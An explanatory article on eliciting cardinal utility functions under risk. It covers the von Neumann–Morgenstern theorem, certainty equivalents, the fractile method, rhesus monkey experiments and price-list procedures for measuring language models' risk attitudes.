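# Eliciting cardinal utility functions from language model agents under risk

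## Cardinal utility and how risky choices reveal it

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In a cardinal utility function, the differences between these numbers are also meaningful, and one can use them to work out how the agent ranks gambles. Economists have long estimated such functions for people by offering them choices between gambles and sure sums of money. Researchers now offer language models the same kind of choice.

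Eliciting a model's utility function is useful in practice because people delegate decisions to models and cannot spell out their preferences for every case. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, argue that when instructions leave a tradeoff open, the model resolves it according to its default attitude to risk. They add that a model can reason well and still choose in ways that reveal no stable preference, because being good at finding correct answers does not guarantee consistent choices when no answer is correct.

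### Ordinal and cardinal utility

An agent that prefers more money to less ranks $100 above $36 and $36 above nothing. The function v(x) = x fits that ranking, with values 0, 36 and 100, and so does u(x) = √x, with values 0, 6 and 10. Both functions imply the same choices between sure amounts, as does any other function that puts the outcomes in the same order. A utility function is called ordinal when only the order of its values matters.

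A lottery, or gamble, is a set of outcomes with stated probabilities that sum to one. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure $36 and a lottery that pays $100 with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that the agent values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Under v, the lottery is worth 50 and the sure amount 36, so the agent takes the lottery. Under u, the lottery is worth 5 and the sure amount 6, so the agent takes the $36. The two functions lead to different choices here even though they rank sure outcomes the same way.

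Lotteries can supply the information that an ordering lacks. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926, and *Decision Theory* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains it with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out where Bangkok lies between the other two, we can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she finds the lottery exactly as good as Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

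### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

That measurement presupposes that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived this from conditions on preferences alone. Write L ≽ M when the agent finds L at least as good as M, and L ~ M when it finds them equally good. Write pL + (1−p)N for the lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise, where L and N may be sure outcomes or lotteries themselves. The four axioms are:

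- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: the comparisons do not run in circles. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse lottery exactly matches anything between them. If L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a p between 0 and 1 such that pL + (1−p)N ~ M.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with a third leaves the preference between them unchanged. For every N and every p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N.

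Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that an agent would refuse even the smallest chance of it for a modest gain. *Decision Theory* notes that many people think they would never risk death for $10, yet they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The expected-utility form depends mostly on the independence axiom, which Levin's lecture notes, *Choice under Uncertainty* (2006), call the more controversial of the two.

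The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. If L gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and M gives it with probability qᵢ, then

L ≽ M if and only if Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ).

The harder half of the proof shows how to build u. If the agent prefers the best outcome to the worst, then by continuity every other outcome xᵢ is exactly as good as some lottery between these two. By independence, a higher chance of the best outcome is always better, so only one such lottery is exactly as good as xᵢ. The utility u(xᵢ) is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery.

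Now take any lottery and replace each prize xᵢ by the best-or-worst lottery that matches it, which independence permits. What remains is one large lottery between the best and the worst outcome, in which the total chance of the best is Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ). The agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher total, and that total is the expected utility. (The argument also assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the single lottery with the same overall chances.)

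The only free choices in this construction were the values 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. We could instead give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5. Bangkok would then get 4, which is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5, and the new function would be 4u + 1. Levin proves that any other function that represents the same preferences by expected utility has the form a + bu, with b positive. Temperature scales are related in the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units but rank temperature differences the same way. Squaring utilities, however, can change the preferences they represent. It turns √x into x, which was enough to reverse the choice between the lottery and the $36.

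Utilities therefore have no absolute level, and different agents' utilities have no common unit. The claim that $100 gives one model twice the utility it gives another is meaningless without some further assumption. One can still compare the sure amounts for which the two models would give up the same lottery, because those amounts are in dollars.

The theorem also doesn't establish how the agent makes its choices. An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of u, whether or not it calculates anything. If its choices violate the axioms, no utility function describes all of them in this way, though software will still return a best-fitting one.

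### Certainty equivalents and risk attitudes

When outcomes are amounts of money, three quantities summarise how an agent treats a lottery. The expected value is the average payoff weighted by probability, which is $50 for an even chance of $100 or nothing. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent finds as good as the lottery. Yildiz (2015), in *Attitudes Towards Risk*, writes it as u⁻¹ of the expected utility, meaning the sum of money whose utility equals the lottery's expected utility. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, so it is positive for an agent that dislikes risk. *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes it as the most income an agent would give up to avoid the risk, and credits the idea to Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*.

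The shape of the function determines the sign of the premium. Here is the same 50-50 lottery over $0 and $100 under three functions:

| Function | Shape | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | concave | 5 | $25 | $25 | risk-averse |
| x | straight | 50 | $50 | $0 | risk-neutral |
| x² | convex | 5,000 | about $70.71 | about −$20.71 | risk-seeking |

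A concave utility function flattens as the amount of money rises, so going from $50 to $100 adds less utility than going from $0 to $50. An agent with this function therefore prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $0 or $100. With a convex function, going from $50 to $100 adds more utility than going from $0 to $50, so the agent prefers the gamble. In general, an agent with an increasing utility function is risk-averse towards every money lottery exactly when the function is concave, which follows from Jensen's inequality.

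Economists measure how strongly the function bends with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −u″(x)/u′(x), which is the rate at which the slope falls divided by the slope. Multiplying u by ten changes no choice but multiplies u″ by ten, and dividing by u′ cancels this factor. For √x the coefficient is 1/(2x), or 0.01 at $50 and 0.005 at $100, so this agent becomes less averse to a gamble of fixed size as the amounts grow. Levin gives a proof that one agent's coefficient is at least as high as another's everywhere exactly when its certainty equivalent for every lottery is no higher than the other's.

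An experimenter does not know u and must infer it from the agent's choices. If the agent is indifferent between a sure $25 and a 50-50 lottery over $0 and $100, then u(25) is halfway between u(0) and u(100), which gives the experimenter one point on the curve. The fractile method finds more points by using the amounts elicited this way as outcomes in new lotteries.

There is some dispute about what a curve obtained this way measures. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* that someone may take a small sure sum over a chance of a large one because she dislikes risk, or because she has little use for a large sum. Expected utility theory combines both reasons in a single function, u. This is harmless for predicting choices between lotteries, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to read the curve as the value the agent places on money when no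 risk is involved.

### What changes when a language model chooses

The theorem concerns an agent with settled preferences, and a language model does not return a settled answer. It produces text in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

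P(i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Here sᵢ is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature, which controls how widely the probabilities spread. The system then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose a prompt labels the lottery A and the sure amount B, and the logit of "A" is one unit higher than that of "B". Counting only those two answers, A is the more likely choice at any temperature, but its probability is about 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2.

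The same question can therefore get different answers, so a single answer is weak evidence. Mikaelson and colleagues deal with this by repeating each question. In one experiment they had models choose between a gamble, with an even chance of 20 points or nothing, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 points. They put each of the eleven versions to the model 50 times and recorded how often it chose each sure amount over the gamble.

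To connect frequencies to utilities one needs a random utility model, in which a random term added to each option's utility makes the better option likelier to win without making it certain. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, use the common logistic form. With EU(R) and EU(S) for the expected utilities of a risky and a safe option,

P(choose R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[EU(R) − EU(S)])),

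where β measures how sharply choice responds to the difference. Apply it to the agent with u = √x, who faces the $100 lottery (expected utility 5) and a sure $36 (utility 6). With β = 1 the agent gambles about 27% of the time, and with β = 3 about 5%. Against a sure $25 the split is even whatever β is, so the certainty equivalent survives the noise as the amount at which choices divide equally.

The noise term can make it hard to infer risk aversion from choices, though. Buchanan and Foster cite a result by Apesteguia and Ballester about models of this form that use some standard families of utility functions. In those families, the utility gap between two options shrinks towards zero as risk aversion grows, so the predicted choices of an extremely risk-averse agent move back towards an even split. One observed choice frequency may then fit two quite different degrees of risk aversion. Buchanan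 and Foster avoid this problem by using a utility index that is linear in the risk parameter.

They also show that, for a single token, the softmax is exactly a random utility model, with the logits as the systematic part and temperature as the scale of the noise. If a model's internals are accessible, a researcher can read the logits directly. Otherwise, she has to estimate them from repeated answers.

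This equivalence holds for every softmax, including that of a model whose answers to money questions are nonsense, because the logits are utilities of *tokens in one prompt*. To get a utility function over outcomes, one must assume that logit gaps track a single underlying function, on a constant scale, across prompts. Buchanan and Foster state that such restrictions do not follow from the architecture and need testing. For instance, scores within one prompt are always transitive, so only comparisons across separate prompts can expose a cycle. The equivalence also covers only one token, and a model that writes out its reasoning first makes many random draws before it reaches A or B.

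### What "agent" means here

In decision theory, an agent is an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. Most research on language models and risk uses the word in a weaker sense. Wang and colleagues call the model an agent because it takes the place of the chooser in the formula. The model picks one of two described lotteries, and no winnings are paid.

A few studies come closer to action. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) infers a utility function from models' decisions to accept or decline contracts. The method assumes that a rational agent is indifferent to a contract when its confidence equals its threshold for accepting. Even fewer studies in this literature test systems that use tools and carry out long tasks, which is what "agent" now suggests to most readers. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict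 behaviour in such settings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities to hypothetical choices and then runs behavioural experiments, and its title suggests a gap between the two.

### When one function is justified

Even for hypothetical answers alone, it is hard to tell when they justify writing down a utility function, because almost any set of answers can produce one. Fitting software returns a best-fitting curve even for random answers, and Wang and colleagues criticize many earlier studies for interpreting the curve without closely checking how well it predicted the model's choices. Building the curve point by point from certainty equivalents has a related weakness. Each answer supplies one new point, so no answer can contradict another as long as the amounts come out in increasing order. The evidence has to come from extra questions whose answers the function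 already implies, and from asking the same questions in a different form. If a model would trade the $100 lottery for $25 when the lottery comes first in the prompt, but requires $45 when it comes second, √x may describe the first set of answers well and still not be the model's utility function.

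## The fractile method step by step

In the fractile method, the experimenter chooses a utility, such as 1/2 or 1/4, and looks for the amount of money that has it, rather than choosing an amount and asking for its utility. The experimenter always asks which sure amount is exactly as good as an even chance of two given prizes. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty: Problems Solved and Unsolved*, presents the method as a way for experimenters and decision analysts to recover a person's utility function, from which they could predict her preferences in any risky situation.

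### The procedure

1. Pick a worst and a best outcome and give them utilities 0 and 1.
2. Find the certainty equivalent of the 50-50 lottery over these two outcomes and give it utility 1/2.
3. Use that amount as a prize in two new lotteries, one that pairs it with the worst outcome and one that pairs it with the best. Their certainty equivalents get utilities 1/4 and 3/4.
4. Do the same between each pair of neighbouring points, which adds 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and continue until the points are close enough together.

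Step 1 only sets the scale, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves the zero and the unit free. The other steps all follow from one equation. Suppose that x has utility s, that y has utility t, and that the agent finds a sure amount c exactly as good as an even chance of x or y. If the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, then

u(c) = ½u(x) + ½u(y) = (s + t)/2.

The utility of each new point is therefore halfway between the utilities of the two prizes in its lottery. In step 2 the prizes have utilities 0 and 1, which gives 1/2. In step 3 the prizes have utilities 0 and 1/2 in the first lottery and 1/2 and 1 in the second, which gives 1/4 and 3/4. The argument also requires that the agent prefer more money to less and that its utility function have no jumps, so that exactly one amount corresponds to each utility level.

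Each round doubles the number of intervals, so after n rounds the experimenter has 2ⁿ − 1 certainty equivalents, spaced 1/2ⁿ apart in utility. Three rounds give seven certainty equivalents. Because utility rises with money, these seven points determine the utility of every amount between $0 and $100 to within 1/8, even without a fitted curve.

Finding a certainty equivalent usually takes several choices, so the number of questions is larger than the number of points. The quickest way is bisection, which offers a sure amount in the middle of the possible range, discards the half that the answer rules out, and repeats. Echenique and Prasad (2019) note in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* that the number of questions then grows only with the logarithm of the precision. On a scale from $0 to $100, placing seven points in brackets less than $1 wide takes about 38 choices if the agent never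 errs. Going through every whole-dollar amount would take about 300, because each round covers the full range again.

When questions depend on earlier answers, subjects can also gain by answering dishonestly. Echenique and Prasad consider an experimenter who raises a sure amount until the subject accepts it, and then pays out one of the questions at random. A subject who accepts at her true certainty equivalent gets something worth as much to her as the lottery. If she holds out a little longer, she may get a sure amount she prefers. In a fractile chain she has another reason to exaggerate, because overstating the first certainty equivalent improves a prize in both of the next lotteries. Echenique and Prasad show that the experimenter can often work back from the exaggerated answer to the true one, or can design the payment so that subjects no longer gain by exaggerating under bisection.

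### An example with a known function

For the earlier agent with u = √x, we divide u by 10 so that $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1. The agent's certainty equivalent for the first lottery is $25, as before, so $25 gets utility 1/2.

The second round uses $25 as a prize. An even chance of $0 or $25 has expected utility 1/4, and solving √c/10 = 1/4 gives a certainty equivalent of $6.25. An even chance of $25 or $100 has expected utility 3/4, which gives $56.25. Four more lotteries, each an even chance of two adjacent amounts, have certainty equivalents of about $1.56, $14.06, $39.06 and $76.56.

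The points are evenly spaced in utility but not in money. The lowest interval is less than $2 wide and the highest is more than $23 wide, so the chain describes this agent's utility function in detail where it is steep and only roughly where it is flat. An experimenter who cares about choices between $80 and $100 would need more rounds at that end.

### The crossed-gamble check

The answers in a chain cannot contradict one another, so a test needs an extra question whose answer the chain already implies.

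The simplest test offers the agent an even chance of the 1/4 point or the 3/4 point, which come from different branches of the chain. This lottery's expected utility is ½ × ¼ + ½ × ¾ = ½, so its certainty equivalent must be the 1/2 point again. For the agent above, an even chance of $6.25 or $56.25 must be worth $25, and it is, because (2.5 + 7.5)/2 = 5 and 5² = 25. The seven-point chain allows more such tests. For instance, an even chance of $1.56 or $76.56 must also be worth $25.

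An agent might instead follow a crude rule that values any 50-50 lottery at the lower prize plus a quarter of the gap between the prizes. Its first answer is $25, the same as the square-root agent's, and its next two are $6.25 and $43.75. The curve through these points flattens as the prize grows, like the utility function of an ordinary risk-averse agent. But the agent values the crossed lottery, over $6.25 and $43.75, at $15.63 instead of the $25 those points imply, so no utility function fits all four answers.

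The acceptable distance from $25 depends on how much the agent's answers vary. If repeated answers to the first question range from $20 to $30, an answer of $23 on the crossed lottery is not evidence of inconsistency, but $15.63 probably is. Because every lottery in the chain uses a probability of 1/2, an agent could pass the check and still give too much weight to a stated chance of 5%.

### How a mistake spreads

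Suppose the square-root agent answers $36 to the first question by accident and answers everything afterwards correctly. The experimenter assigns utility 1/2 to $36, though its true utility is 0.6, and then builds two lotteries on it. The agent's correct answers to those are $9 and $64. All seven points end up too high:

| Utility the experimenter assigns | Amount in the correct chain | Amount after the mistake | True utility of that amount |
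|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | $1.56 | $2.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | $6.25 | $9.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.375 | $14.06 | $20.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | $25.00 | $36.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.625 | $39.06 | $49.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | $56.25 | $64.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.875 | $76.56 | $81.00 | 0.90 |

The error in utility is largest at the first point, where it is 0.1, and shrinks evenly towards both ends. The curve still looks smooth, so the mistake is hard to see. A least-squares fit of the power function xᵃ to these points gives an exponent of about 0.62 instead of 0.5, so a single mistake makes the agent look noticeably less risk-averse than it is.

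The crossed-gamble check detects this error. The agent values an even chance of $9 or $64 at $30.25, while the chain implies $36. In utility terms, $30.25 is half as far from the true midpoint as $36. Restarting the chain from $30.25 therefore halves the error, provided the agent maximises expected utility and makes no new mistakes. The experimenter cannot tell from a failed check which of these conditions was violated, so the first step is to ask the original question again.

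A bias in every answer is worse than a single error. If each answer lands 0.04 too high in utility, the 1/2 point is off by 0.04, the 1/4 point by 0.06 and the 3/8 point by 0.09, because each later point combines part of the earlier errors with its own. *Lottery Equivalents* (1986), a short article on assessing utility functions, lists this as a drawback of the standard techniques, describing bias as "propagated and even magnified" along a chain. With human subjects, the first answer may also influence how they give later ones. Farquhar warns in *Utility Assessment Methods* (1982) that people anchor on an early answer and adjust too little from it, and he expects this problem in chains of midpoints.

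### From points to a curve

To predict choices over other amounts, the experimenter has to fill in the function between the points. Straight lines are the simplest option, but they make the slope change abruptly at the points and imply that the agent is risk-neutral towards any gamble whose outcomes lie between two neighbouring points. The usual alternative is to fit a family of functions with a few adjustable parameters, such as xᵃ. Fitting smooths out noise but rules out some shapes. A power function, for example, is concave everywhere or convex everywhere, so it cannot describe an agent that seeks risk with small amounts and avoids it with large ones.

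A spline is more flexible because it consists of several polynomial pieces, joined smoothly at points called knots. With too many knots it will fit the errors in the data, so researchers usually allow only a few, and they often require the curve to rise throughout. This is reasonable for money, but it means researchers can't use the fitted curve to check whether the agent prefers more to less and need to test that separately.

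A random utility model can instead be fitted directly to the individual choices, without first estimating points on the utility curve. Bujold, Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz (2021) did this in *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* because errors carry forward through the chain. If the first certainty equivalent is measured as $36 when it is really $25, the next lottery pays $0 or $36 instead of $0 or $25. The model can still use choices about that lottery, because it doesn't assume that $36 has utility 1/2. However, the result now depends on the assumed form of the noise as well as on the family of functions. Bujold and his co-authors compared five families by how well they predicted choices left out of the fit and by a score that penalises extra parameters. A two-parameter family that can switch from convex to concave did better than the one-parameter power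 function.

### Varying the probability instead

In the fractile method, the experimenter fixes the probability at 1/2 and searches for an amount. The probability-equivalent method, used in the example of the three holidays, involves searching for a probability with the amount fixed. With money, the experimenter offers a lottery that pays either $100 or nothing, and varies the chance of $100 until the agent finds the lottery exactly as good as a sure $36. That chance is the utility of $36, which is 60% for the square-root agent.

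The main advantage of this method is that the questions do not depend on one another. Each lottery uses only the best and worst outcomes, so a mistake about $36 does not affect the other estimates. The experimenter can also choose which amounts to ask about and check the answers for contradictions. For example, an agent is inconsistent if it requires a 60% chance of the best outcome in exchange for $36 but only a 55% chance for $40. Singpurwalla (2009), in *The Utility of Reliability and Survival*, treats such reversals as a difficulty and suggests gambles between adjacent points, which make them less likely. But these gambles use earlier results as prizes, so a mistake in one answer can again affect later ones.

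The method's weakness is that it uses many different probabilities. If an agent overrates small chances and underrates large ones, each point on the curve is off by a different amount. The two methods can be used to check each other. If an agent gives $25 as its certainty equivalent for an even chance of $100 or nothing, it should later answer that a 50% chance of $100 is exactly as good as a sure $25. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985) reports four experiments built on linked questions of this kind. According to the paper, even agents that distort probabilities in a fixed way should pass. This makes sense because they would distort the same 50% in both questions. A failure would suggest that the form of the question changes the answer.

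Both methods also include a sure amount in every question, so an agent's special liking for certainty will affect every answer. To avoid this, *Lottery Equivalents* proposes comparing lotteries only with other lotteries. The trade-off method of Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, goes further and recovers utilities without relying on the stated probabilities.

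### Origins in decision analysis

Attempts to measure utility from actual gambles go back at least to Mosteller and Nogee in 1951, who, as Singpurwalla recounts, looked at the proportion of times a subject chose various gambles. Chains of certainty equivalents became popular in decision analysis, where an analyst helps a client, such as a company, to make a difficult choice under uncertainty. The outcome need not be money. Farquhar mentions market share, response time and the number of defective units. By 1982 he could review about two dozen methods, half of them new, and he complained that practitioners relied too heavily on chaining because it was so simple. (Names differ in this literature. Farquhar lists a "fractile" method separately from chaining methods, one of which he calls "midpoints".)

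Farquhar describes comparing gambles as one of five steps. Before the comparisons, the analyst prepares the client and establishes some general properties, such as whether more is always better. Afterwards, the analyst selects a utility function and checks it for consistency. When answers conflict, the client can reconsider and revise them. Farquhar notes that much of the effort goes into encouraging consistent answers.

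Revising the answers is sensible if the aim is to help someone reach a decision she can stand behind. It would spoil an experiment that tests whether the chooser had a consistent utility function to begin with, because the revisions remove evidence of inconsistency. Farquhar's other main recommendation, to use more than one method and compare the results, suits both purposes.

### Monkeys choosing between gambles

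The fractile method only requires an agent to make choices, not to state a value or understand the word "indifferent". Wolfram Schultz's group at Cambridge has used it to measure utility functions in rhesus monkeys, with fruit juice in place of money.

In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) trained two monkeys to read horizontal bars on a screen, where a higher bar meant more juice. One bar stood for a sure reward, and two bars stood for an even chance of either amount. The monkey chose an option by looking at it. To find a certainty equivalent, they kept the gamble fixed and adjusted the sure amount after every choice, raising it if the monkey had gambled and lowering it if the monkey had taken the sure reward. The steps became smaller when the monkey switched between the options and larger when it repeated a choice. The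 search ended when the step fell below 0.02 ml, usually after 15 to 20 trials.

The chain began with a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml. On one day its certainty equivalent was 0.76 ml, which is more than the expected value of 0.65 ml, so the monkey was risk-seeking for this gamble. The experimenters gave 0.76 ml a utility of 1/2 and used it in two new gambles, one between 0.1 and 0.76 ml and one between 0.76 and 1.2 ml. They then measured more points towards the ends of the scale, down to a utility of about 0.06 and up to about 0.94, but skipped 3/8 and 5/8. They measured each gamble several times and used the average in the next step, which reduces the effect of any single bad measurement. They ran the chain 14 times with one monkey and 15 times with the other, fitted a spline with three knots to each run and averaged the curves.

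Both curves were convex for small amounts of juice, then roughly straight, then concave. Direct measurements agreed with this. The monkeys valued a gamble between 0.1 and 0.4 ml at more than its expected value, and a gamble between 0.9 and 1.2 ml at less. In case the monkeys had learned to exploit the adaptive procedure, Stauffer and colleagues repeated both measurements with sure amounts that did not depend on earlier choices. They found the same pattern.

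The most important test used twelve gambles that were not used to build the curves. It serves the same purpose as a crossed gamble but covers much more of the range. The curves predicted the new certainty equivalents well. Any sensible function would predict some of this, because gambles with more juice are worth more, so the experimenters removed the part of the predictions and measurements that expected value could explain. What remained of each still matched, so the bends in the curves carried information about the monkeys' choices.

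Stauffer and colleagues also recorded dopamine neurons, which respond when a reward is larger than expected, in a task without choices. In each of three gambles, the better outcome was 0.15 ml above the average. The neurons responded most strongly in the gamble between 0.5 and 0.8 ml, where the utility curves were steepest. Responses to outcomes below the average showed no such pattern across the recorded neurons as a whole. The match is therefore only partial, but the neural measurement doesn't depend on curve fitting.

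Using the same probability in every gamble keeps probability distortion from affecting the curvature only if the chooser treats 1/2 as 1/2. The agent with the crude rule values money in proportion to its amount but treats every even chance of the better prize as a chance of one quarter, so the fractile method gives it a curved utility function. Stauffer and colleagues argue that distortion could not have affected the curvature, because every gamble in the chain used the same probability. This is weaker than their other arguments, though they do cite evidence that distortion is smallest at 1/2.

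### Risky and riskless choices compared

If u measures how much the monkey values juice, it should also describe choices without risk. Bujold, Seak and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys*, tested this with two monkeys and amounts up to 0.5 ml. They used the fractile chain for risky choices. For riskless choices, they offered two sure amounts that differed by 0.02, 0.04 or 0.06 ml and recorded how often the monkey picked the larger one. In a random utility model with constant noise, the monkey makes fewer mistakes where its utility function is steeper, so the error rates give the slope at each amount. Adding up the slopes gives a utility curve.

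The risky curve was S-shaped, convex and then concave, while the riskless one was close to a straight line. Allowing for probability distortion in the risky choices narrowed the gap, but the curves still differed significantly in both monkeys. The riskless curve also correlated with how often the monkeys picked the larger sure amount (0.44 and 0.48), while the risky curve showed little correlation (0.10 and 0.09, neither distinguishable from zero).

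Mikaelson and colleagues' worry that a curve from gambles mixes the value of money with the dislike of risk therefore has some experimental support, at least for two monkeys and juice. But to tell 0.30 ml from 0.32 ml, a monkey must distinguish two lines at almost the same height, so the error rate may partly reflect how well it can see the difference. Bujold, Seak and colleagues acknowledge that such choices resemble a perceptual task and that a different assumption about the noise might change the result.

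### Does the curve depend on the range?

An agent with u = √x values an even chance of $0 or $25 at $6.25, whether or not anyone has offered it $100. So a chain that covers only small amounts should reproduce the lower part of the chain that covers all of them, apart from the scale. In a similar check, Stauffer and colleagues took a separate measurement between 0 and 0.5 ml and found only the convex part of the full curve, as a fixed function predicts.

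Bujold, Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz examined the question at greater length and got a different answer. They kept three monkeys on one range of rewards for weeks at a time before switching to another. The ranges were low (0 to 0.5 ml), high (0.5 to 1.0 ml) and full (0 to 1.0 ml), except that one monkey had a full range of 0.1 to 1.3 ml and no high range. If the utility function is fixed, the curve for the low range is the first part of the full curve. If it adapts completely, the S-shape shrinks to fit between 0 and 0.5 ml, and a reward of 0.4 ml goes from relatively small to relatively large.

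To see where a monkey fell between these extremes, they compared areas under the curves:

adaptation = (A_measured − A_fixed) / (A_adapted − A_fixed).

Here A_measured is the area under the curve for the narrow range, A_fixed is the area if that curve were a segment of the full-range curve, and A_adapted is the area if the full-range curve had shrunk to fit the narrow range. A value of 0 means no adaptation and 1 means complete adaptation.

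| Monkey | Low range | High range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| B | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.98 | not tested |

The method alone does not seem to produce these numbers. When the researchers simulated a chooser with one fixed function and analysed its choices in the same way, they got 0.01 for the low range and 0.10 for the high one. Adaptation was slow. After a switch between ranges, the point at which monkeys A and B went from seeking risk to avoiding it was still shifted towards the rewards of earlier weeks. Monkey C, whose two sets of measurements were 54 weeks apart, showed almost complete adaptation.

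The 2014 result might have looked different because those monkeys adapt slowly and had not spent long enough on small rewards, but no one has tested this. Three animals, each on its own schedule, are also too few to show how much a typical monkey adapts. The researchers tested monkeys A and B on further gambles within each range. Except in monkey B's full range, both monkeys sought and avoided risk where the curve for that range predicted. A utility function can therefore pass an out-of-sample test in the range where it was measured and still give wrong predictions for the same amounts of juice when the range changes.

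## Measuring a certainty equivalent in a language model

A language model that gets each question in a fresh session has no memory of the earlier ones. An experimenter can therefore ask the same question hundreds of times without fatigue or learning affecting the answers, which is impossible with people or monkeys. Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities describe a complete procedure based on such repeats.

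### From prompt to choice curve

The procedure is a price list, a series of choices between a fixed lottery and a rising sure amount. The lottery is again an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. (Tokens here are an invented currency, not pieces of text.) The prompt tells the model that it is playing a choice game and must pick one option. Option A is exactly 5 tokens and option B is the lottery. The prompt asks the model to assess internally which is better for it, then answer with a letter. Other prompts replace the 5 with each whole number from 6 to 15. Running each of the 11 prompts 50 times takes 550 calls per certainty equivalent.

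Some experiments with people show the whole list at once and ask where the subject would switch. Mikaelson and colleagues instead present each choice separately, with no hint that there are others, because the range of a visible list could serve as a reference point. Asking separately also makes it possible for a subject's answers to contradict one another, which can't happen when the subject states a single switch point. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes a small literature on whether the format affects people's choices, in which researchers compare how often subjects take the safer option when a choice is presented alone and when it is part of a list.

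The prompt's wording can also influence the result. For gambles over dollars, Mikaelson and colleagues' prompt states the lottery's expected value, which a risk-neutral chooser would compare with the sure amount.

The order of the options can also affect the estimate. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers willingness to pay from models' choices, found that smaller models often show a strong order bias. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore present every choice equally often in both orders. Suppose a model favours whichever option comes first. It accepts 9 tokens or more when the sure amount comes first, but only 12 or more when the lottery comes first. The first order alone would put the switch at about 8.5 tokens, and the second at about 11.5. With both orders pooled, the model takes 9, 10 or 11 tokens half the time, and the estimate is 10.

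The pooled answers look indecisive, although this model's answers are consistent within each order. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore account for option order when they measure how gradually a model switches. A model that always answers "A" would choose the sure option half the time at every amount, so it would have no switch point.

### Fitting the curve

The raw result is a set of eleven percentages, one for each sure amount. To find where they cross 50%, Mikaelson and colleagues first rescale the sure amount x to u = (x − L)/(H − L), where L and H are the lowest and highest amounts on the list. They then fit a logistic curve:

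P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁u))).

The curve crosses 50% where β₀ + β₁u = 0, so the certainty equivalent on the rescaled list is −β₀/β₁. For example, if the fit gives β₀ = −9 and β₁ = 20, the crossing is at u = 0.45, which is 9.5 tokens on the list from 5 to 15. A larger slope β₁ means a sharper switch. In this example, the share of choices for the sure amount rises from 25% to 75% over 2 ln 3/β₁ = 0.11 of the list, or about 1.1 tokens.

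If a model always gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens or less and always takes the sure amount when it is 10 or more, a steeper curve always fits better, so the fitted slope would grow towards infinity. Mikaelson and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty on large coefficients. The penalty hardly affects the certainty equivalent, which depends only on the ratio of the two coefficients.

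To find the 95% interval, the software tries many candidate values for the crossing. For each one, it finds the best curve that crosses 50% there and keeps the candidate if that curve fits the answers almost as well as the best curve overall, with a log-likelihood at most 1.92 lower. To estimate how much the result would vary if they repeated the experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues also simulate 50 new answers at each amount from the observed percentages and refit the curve, repeating this 2,000 times.

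### Why an expected-value maximiser scores 9.5

A model that always picks the option with the higher expected value should have a certainty equivalent of 10 for this lottery. It gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 11. At 10 the options tie, so the estimate depends on what the model does there. If it always takes the sure 10, its answers switch between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve gives an estimate of about 9.5. If it always gambles at 10, the estimate is 10.5.

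Several current models show the first pattern. Of the nine models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested on tokens, four had a certainty equivalent of 9.50, with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98, when choosing for themselves. In their comparison of GPT models, they treat 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. A reader who saw the 9.50 without knowing the list would infer a risk premium of half a token, or 5% of the expected value.

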